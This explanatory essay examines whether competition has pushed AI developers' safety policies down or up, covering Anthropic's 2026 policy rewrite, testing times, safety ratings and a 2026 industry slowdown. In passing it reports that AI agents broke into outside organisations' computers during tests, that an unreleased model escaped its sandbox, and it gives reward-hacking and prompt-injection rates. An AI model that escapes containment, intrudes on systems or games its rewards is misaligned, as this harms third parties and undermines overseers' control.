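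The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Its promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, and they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

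| If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready and... | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause training | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause training | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause training, or openly lower the requirement | No promise to delay |

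Anthropic now promises least in the situation in the bottom row, which is where a race to the bottom would happen. That situation is also likely. Technical leads have recently lasted only weeks, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. It is also unlikely to be sure that all its close rivals have strong safeguards. If it had four close rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of proving that its safeguards were strong, the chance that all four would do so would be about 41%.

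The old promise also had an escape clause. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The rewrite therefore changed the default more than the principle. Anthropic previously had to stop unless a rival's carelessness excused it, whereas it now has to stop only if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful.

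In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, similarly argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

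### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It argues in the policy that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

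Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of what rivals might do, not because of anything it said they had done. This still fits the definition of a race to the bottom, in which a competitor may lower its standards just because it fears a rival will.

Anthropic (2026) also gives three reasons that do not depend so directly on rivals:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
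- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. RAND, for instance, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and expects it to need help from the national security community.

These reasons also depend partly on competition. A company without rivals could wait until an impossible requirement became possible to meet. Waiting is unacceptable to Anthropic largely because others would move ahead, though investors might also object and a delay would postpone the benefits of the technology. The complaint about governments is also tied to competition, because a law that held every developer to the same requirements would have removed much of the reason to drop them.

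The ambiguous thresholds are the best evidence for a cause other than rivalry, because a developer with no rivals would have found them just as hard to measure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgments than it would like. The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

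A threshold like that also gives a company a bad incentive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* sets out this argument for the change: Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Removing the penalty may make the company more honest about what its models can do, but it also removes the pause.

Tegmark criticized the rewrite, telling Axios that "all of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives." He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. Later in 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among Anthropic's failings, along with its heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of the company's costly choices, including aggressive filtering of biological information, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell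 to companies based in China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

In a November 2026 essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since claimed that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If this is right, competition has not stopped Anthropic from adopting some safeguards that hurt it commercially. Mowshowitz agrees that several of the choices were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make some of them.

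### Did Anthropic's safeguards fall along with its promise?

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it was free to pause even where it had not promised to. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it went a little further, stating that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but it kept the clause about a significant lead. This is still not a promise to pause, so these revisions did not restore what the February rewrite removed.

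There is less evidence that safeguards have weakened in practice. In its new policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It also aimed to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it achieved this on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the example suggests that it strengthened its safeguards.

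The policy has also had some effect since the rewrite. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The activation doesn't show whether the company would hold back a valuable model while a careless rival was close behind.

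Anthropic dropped a promise and names rivals as a reason. This is the strongest documented case of a frontier developer weakening a commitment because of competition, but it does not yet involve removing a protection from a model in use.

The test for a race between governments is whether they respond more when others loosen their rules than when others tighten them, and it also works for these two policies. OpenAI's exception lets it respond to a rival's weak safeguards, but there is no equivalent for strong ones. Anthropic's policy is more balanced and looks more like a stag hunt. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, the company promises "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily a delay.

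### When the customer wants fewer limits

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the government's classified networks.

OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics are right, the government got fewer restrictions by changing suppliers.

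This case does not clearly fit a race to the bottom, because the pressure came from the buyer and neither company clearly lowered its standards because of the other. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer. OpenAI may have been willing to accept the same terms regardless of what Anthropic did, and it had probably been negotiating before Anthropic refused, since classified contracts usually take time to arrange.

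Competition still mattered, because it gave the buyer another supplier to turn to. If Anthropic had been the only company with a capable enough model, the Defense Department would have had to accept its limits, do without the model, or try to force the company to change them. With two suppliers, the limits that apply in practice can weaken while both companies' policies stay the same, because the customer moves to the more permissive one. New York's drivers similarly chose lenient garages. Unlike those drivers, the government can also punish a supplier.

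The refusal lost Anthropic one customer but brought it some consumers, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the following days. How many it gained is unclear, because downloading an app is free and people may do it out of curiosity or to make a point. Anthropic's rise among Ramp's business customers began long before the refusal, so its coding tools are a more likely explanation for that rise than its principles.

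Other companies will have noticed both reactions. Anthropic survived refusing a powerful customer, but a developer with fewer consumers to impress or more government contracts to lose might conclude that refusing is too risky.

Anthropic was rewriting its safety policy at about the time of its dispute with the government over weapons and surveillance, and Axios mentions the two events together. Political pressure is therefore another possible explanation for the rewrite. But it would be odd for Anthropic to weaken a policy on catastrophic risks to please the government while openly defying it on the issues it had complained about.

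### Less time for testing

In the best-known allegation about developers' practices, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months before. People had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge.

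If the sources are right, this case meets both parts of the standard, because OpenAI reduced its testing and rivals were a reason. But the sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how much testing OpenAI did or why. OpenAI replied that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

OpenAI published the new Preparedness Framework a few days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* links the timing to the reports of shorter reviews. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. When OpenAI's safety group wants more evidence, experts carry out slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts to misuse the model.

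*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, a news report from the same day, describes the automated tests as a way to speed up product development. OpenAI says newer methods let it improve models with less training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. Both descriptions could be accurate. The newer methods made frequent releases possible, but a company still chooses how often to release, and one with close rivals has more reason to release often.

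By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. If either had tested every release for six months, as GPT-4 was, it would have had between four and seven models in testing at any time. Testing each release for that long would make little sense if most were small updates. A fairer comparison would include only models with substantially new abilities, but no public data set seems to do this.

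Shorter testing can also include just as many checks, because a computer can run overnight a set of questions that would take people weeks. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for. OpenAI describes them as measuring "proxies" for dangerous capabilities, and keeps the expert tests partly to check that the proxies work. According to the Financial Times, one person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Automation is a good answer to the criticism of shorter testing only if it would now find such capabilities in a few days.

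One of the more precise figures in circulation, that competition has made evaluations "40 to 60% shorter", appears to have no traceable source. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it, because developers don't regularly publish how many days they spend testing each model.

Information on staff and computing power is nearly as scarce. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related matters. This gives some idea of how much staff a serious safeguard requires, but it covers one standard at one company, and there is no later figure to compare it with. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working to control future AI. People familiar with the team told reporters the following year that it had never received that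 much. Even if they were right, this would not show that rivals were the reason, because OpenAI could have given the computing power to products simply because products earn money.

### System cards that came late

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. Its timing is easier to check than the length of testing, because anyone can compare the card's date with the model's release date.

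Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. But people outside the company were already using the model, which could do the same harm whether or not Google called it experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish a model card until August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing the model without one.

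These cases show that companies were late to disclose their tests, but not that they were late to run them, because a company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up. The cases also don't show that rivals were the reason for the delay. Google had an obvious incentive to hurry, since Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index from OpenAI's o1, but there is no public evidence that Google would have held the release until the model card was ready if the lead had been secure. xAI may have just cared less about publishing a card.

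Publishing a model card weeks after release removes a check on the developer, because outsiders can't read the test results and object before the public is exposed to the model. It also makes it harder for rivals to be careful, because they can't tell whether the company that has just overtaken them skipped its tests or just hasn't published the results. A rival that assumes the worst may decide that running its own tests would put it too far behind.

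### When rivals are not the reason

Developers have also relaxed safeguards for reasons that have little visible connection with competitors. In the 2025 update that introduced its exception for careless rivals, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. Fortune reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

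Several examples come from Anthropic. Its first policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval forced its teams to rush, and that testing less often would make the tests better. This is plausible, and the quality of the tests matters more than a three-day delay. But six months is a long time in an industry that now releases models every few weeks. The policy did also require earlier tests if a model became much more capable.

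In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with lasting access to the systems that run its models. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of people using one. The timing suggests that the company may have found the original standard too hard to meet before a launch it didn't want to postpone. Competition could explain the hurry, but so could a wish to start selling a finished product.

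Some failures are mistakes. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside companies during tests. In Anthropic's case, this happened partly because the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally connected a test system to the internet. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes this alongside the companies' race to go public. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo blamed companies like these for "moving fast and breaking things" in pursuit of market share.

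People make more mistakes when they hurry, but they also misconfigure computers without being rushed. Showing that competition contributed would require comparing mistakes on hurried and unhurried projects, as Hill and Stein did for protein structures using a detailed public archive. For AI models, developers usually publish only the release date and their own account of the tests.

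## Has competition raised safety standards among AI developers?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also strengthen safeguards. When it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape future laws. It called this a "race to the top". In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that November, Anthropic's chief executive invited governments to join in, so that companies and countries could "build off each others' ideas".

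Competition raises standards this way only if a frontier developer gains customers, staff or standing by adopting a safeguard its rivals lack, and the rivals then copy it to share in the gain or avoid losing business.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a month, and a developer that has it alone takes $5 million a month of profit from its rival. (The figures are invented.) The change in one developer's monthly profit is then:

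| | Rival doesn't adopt it | Rival adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't adopt it | 0 | −$5 million |
| Developer adopts it | +$3 million | −$2 million |

Each developer does better by adopting the safeguard whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up $2 million a month poorer. This is a prisoner's dilemma that works in the public's favor, but only if customers care enough about the safeguard. If it drew only $1 million of profit from the rival, a developer that adopted it alone would lose $1 million a month, and neither would adopt it.

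Anthropic took the first step. It says its policy pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It switched them on for its most capable models in May 2025. The other two steps are harder to establish.

### Who copied Anthropic, and why?

In a passage reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic credits the idea of a frontier safety policy to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic says that its own policy encouraged both. The order of events is consistent with that, but METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry and all three companies were worried about similar dangers, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind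 might have written policies without Anthropic's example.

Google DeepMind published its policy just before a government summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies later joined the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025.

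The pledge's deadline was a second summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its policy about a week before the summit and 17 months after Anthropic published its own. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted that several more companies would publish in the following week to look as if they were keeping their promise. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs that month.

All twelve companies with policies had signed the Seoul pledge. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, still had no published policy in mid-2026.

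If fear of losing customers to Anthropic had driven companies to copy it, its close competitors should have published policies and distant ones should not have needed to. Yet the twelve include G42, an Emirati technology group, and Naver, a South Korean search company, neither of which competes much with Anthropic. Mistral and Zhipu, which both sell rival models, signed the pledge and published nothing. After the first three policies, a public promise with a deadline therefore seems to have done more than competition. (Signing was voluntary, so companies that already planned to publish a policy may have been more willing to sign.)

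Companies were also less likely to copy the demanding parts. METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each common element:

| Element | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
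| Testing meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Four of the eight companies with conditions for halting development (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned promises to pause by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

A count like METR's also makes the policies look more alike than they are. Cohere's focuses on dangers such as malware and discriminatory decisions, and Anthropic's on catastrophes. Even the leading developers have moved in different directions. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Neither company followed the other, so neither change set off a race.

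The weapons filters are a better possible example of copying, because they are a working safeguard. Anthropic notes that other companies have since added similar filters, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out three months after Anthropic turned on its own. But OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for a model that could help novices make biological weapons. Both companies' models were approaching that ability in 2025, so the companies may have needed filters at about the same time for the same reason.

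The clearest example of one developer copying another's safeguard began in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, would do the same. By December OpenAI had announced that it was allowing at least some form of this, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. It is unclear how much access the evaluators will get. Both companies were also under heavy political pressure at the time, which could have influenced OpenAI as much as Anthropic's example did.

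### Do customers reward safety?

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have a lot to lose if an AI model leaks their data or breaks their software. A Fortune profile of the company includes a section headed "Safety leads to sales". That claim is plausible, but the available figures offer little support for it.

If businesses chose suppliers on safety, a company's market share should rise when its safety improves relative to its rivals'. Anthropic's share of Ramp's business customers quadrupled in the year to April 2026. Over roughly the same period, from July 2025 to July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's score for Anthropic's safety practices went from 2.64 to 2.66, while OpenAI's rose from 2.10 to 2.28. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on safety therefore shrank slightly. Better coding tools are a simpler explanation for Anthropic's gains than buyers starting to care more about safety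 that year, though they may have.

Anthropic's revenue then grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models, data retention problems with another, and a strong new model from OpenAI. Anthropic had the industry's highest safety rating at the time. If Mowshowitz is right, that rating did little to make up for models that people found less useful.

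Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share offering that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That gives it a reason to avoid a disaster that customers would hear about, but it doesn't mean customers will pay for extra caution beforehand. Anthropic also acknowledged that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, though this is not a forecast, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

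Safety can also help a developer attract staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a reputation for caution presumably helps it hire researchers who worry about AI. Those researchers may leave if they are disappointed, as Jacob Coxon did when he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. A developer that depends on such people could be hurt by lowering its standards even if its customers don't mind.

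Businesses may want safer models but be unable to tell which are safer, since most public data comes from the developers' own tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a tracker that runs the same 17 sets of tests on models from many developers. One set measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another set measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two of Google's larger models did best, with attackers succeeding about 2.4% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

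Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. It has a fair chance of doing so for these two faults, because they hurt the customer. A company that wants an AI model to handle its email now has a good reason to avoid one that strangers can take over. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but the same company has much less reason to care about this weakness.

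### Faults that get in a developer's way

A developer may also improve safety because it wants to release models faster. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment (making models behave as people intend).

Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. One AI model holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or other bad behavior. A second AI model then scores the results. Anthropic's Jan Leike has called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that researchers can change how they train a model, run the audit again, and see whether the score improves. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, and that Google and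 OpenAI made progress as well as Anthropic.

Competition could plausibly have helped. A developer that releases a model every month can't spend three weeks auditing each one by hand, so it will value a tool that does the job in a day. But we can't tell from the falling scores how much was due to competition, because researchers might have built the same tools without rivals. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". If xAI faced much the same competition and didn't make the same progress, competition alone wasn't enough, and a developer's own priorities must matter too.

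A score can also become less informative when researchers train models to improve it, because a model may learn to behave well in the kind of conversation an auditor creates and still behave badly elsewhere. A few months after Rinehart's article, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside companies during tests, so the better scores of 2025 had not ruled out serious misbehavior.

Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become more capable. He relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people mostly learn what is safe by trying things, finding faults and correcting them. On this view, stopping development because the next step might be dangerous also keeps people from learning how to manage the danger. The argument is strongest when people can recover from their mistakes and have time to learn from them. Anthropic has told investors that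 new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the limits of a race to the top a year earlier, in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025). He agrees that competition can fix some problems. When a model is unreliable, customers complain, and once one developer finds a fix, its rivals have to find one quickly. In April 2025, for example, users objected that ChatGPT had started flattering them excessively, and Altman promised fixes within days. Even then, it was unclear whether the fixes had worked. Adler tested ChatGPT afterwards and described the results as "extremely weird".

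Adler's main objection is that making developers safer on average doesn't ensure that none of them is dangerous. Meta took 17 months to publish a safety policy, and a less cautious company might never publish one. This matters most for catastrophic risks, where one careless developer could cause enormous harm even if the others are careful.

Rare dangers also produce few complaints. If a model gives dangerous help to one user in fifty million, almost every customer will have a good experience, and the one who gets the help won't complain. Rinehart's mechanism can still reduce such a danger if the same audit happens to catch it or the developer chooses to look for it, but the developer can't expect customers to pay for that work.

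### What do independent ratings show?

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, rates developers on safety about twice a year. It publishes the ratings to pressure companies through their reputations, because it thinks competition may otherwise reward profit over safety. If this pressure works, the ratings should help create the race to the top that they measure.

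For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, from public documents and a survey it sent them. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and choosing for themselves how much weight to give each. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

The scores below come from that edition and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

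| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
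| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 (F) |

In a race to the top, the laggards should catch up with the leaders. This happened in the second half of 2025, when the average score of the seven companies in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, but by July 2026 the average had fallen to 1.47. Of the eight companies rated in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved. The gap between Anthropic and xAI grew from 1.41 points to 2.01 in a year.

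The leading companies have done better over a longer period. In the institute's first index, in December 2024, Anthropic got a C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. All three grades have risen since, though most of the gain came before 2026. It looks as if a few leading companies pushed one another to improve for a while, with little effect on most of the others.

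Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and one grader changing their mind could easily cause a drop that small. The institute also added two indicators between the last two editions. Panelists who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how much a missing whistleblower policy matters compared with weak tests for biological weapons.

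The grades also depend a lot on what companies publish. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and a developer with good private safeguards can score badly if it doesn't disclose them. A fuller document can apparently earn a better grade even if the company has promised less. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition in which the institute urged the company to reverse its retreat from its promise to pause.

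eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index's scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Gray Swan's tests come closer because they measure a model's behavior, but they can't show whether its developer would delay a dangerous release. A buyer who wanted to reward safety would need both kinds of rating. Judging whether competition raises standards would also require knowing why a company's rating changed, which neither kind can show.

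The institute campaigns for regulation, and one of the seven panelists runs a group that does the same, so companies may suspect the graders of being harsh. Harsh grading would lower every company's grades, but it wouldn't easily explain why xAI's fell by half while Meta's rose. The panel's lowest grades are also hard to attribute to a few strict graders. In what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, no company has earned more than a D+, and six of the nine got an F.

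### Where the law sets a floor

Anthropic also hoped that its policy would inform legislation, and here it has a better case. Several governments now require developers to do things that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first did voluntarily:

- **California's SB 53** requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities.
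- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frontier developers to create and publish a framework for catastrophic risks.
- **The EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so that they plan for a danger before it arrives.

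The prospect of these laws may explain some of the changes that Anthropic attributes to competition. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. xAI did so while its overall rating was falling, which suggests that a company with little interest in a reputation for safety may still publish a document if the law requires one.

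A law can also raise safety standards where customers don't pay for safety. In the earlier example, a safeguard that cost $2 million a month and drew only $1 million in profit from a rival wasn't worth adopting. If the law fined any developer without it $3 million a month, both would adopt it, and neither would lose customers to the other. As with California's exhaust rules, the requirement may also benefit people outside the market where it applies.

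But the current laws mostly set minimum requirements for disclosure, and much weaker ones for safeguards. SB 53 lets developers define their own thresholds. Suppose one company adds strong safeguards once a model can help a science graduate make a known weapon, and another waits until a model can help an expert invent a new one. Both could comply by publishing a framework and following it, although the second would release far more dangerous models with weak safeguards.

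Because companies have a duty to follow their published frameworks, breaking a promise in one can be illegal. This duty may also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents to comply with the new laws, while keeping their better-known voluntary policies. A regulator might be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

Anthropic itself no longer expects voluntary action to be enough. The 2026 rewrite of its safety policy separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it thinks the whole industry needs. The second set in effect lists safeguards that the race to the top hasn't produced.

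A stronger minimum standard would set requirements for safety work itself as well as its documentation. Adler has proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that a developer couldn't get ahead by testing for less time than its rivals. This would protect testing time, the safeguard that a close race threatens most directly, although a company could still run poor tests during the required period.

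Outside audits would help, but not all developers want them to be compulsory. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Both could be true, because a company can adopt some safeguards voluntarily while resisting measures it can't control.

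Rules also need enforcement. Europe has been a leader in regulating AI, yet its best-known developer, Mistral, came last in the July 2026 index. Without audits or an active regulator, a careful developer can't be sure that its rivals are following their own frameworks, and is still tempted to cut safeguards before they do.

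## What did rivals do when a developer slowed down in 2026?

In 2026 several developers slowed down before any law required it. Their rivals would be expected to keep going in a prisoner's dilemma, but to slow down too in a stag hunt if they could check that the slowdown was real.

Break-ins by AI agents led to the slowdown. During tests and training in the spring and summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organizations' computers without permission, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

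### Two companies pause in August

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

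Anthropic also slowed down, though it may not have been reacting to its rival. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had its own reason to do so, because in July it had searched 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations. The two companies discovered similar faults in the same summer, so each may have paused because of what it found in its own systems.

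### Amodei's plan and the replies

By early September OpenAI was asking other developers to slow down with it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on September 6 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Three days later Axios published Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman then told staff at a meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

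Siddiqui also reports that so many people were using OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A developer with such a shortage gives up less by pausing its training, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers.

On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose terms the debate adopted (Amodei, 2026). He borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter by AI company employees and used it to mean that developers should improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

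In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He also saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning, and feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He now believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers have so much to study in current models.

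Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one that would let rivals verify the other two.

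Altman agreed almost immediately, and Elon Musk also supported the idea, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, noting that Meta had already delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported on September 15. His position is at least coherent, since a developer that delays a model when it finds a problem may not see what a general slowdown would add.

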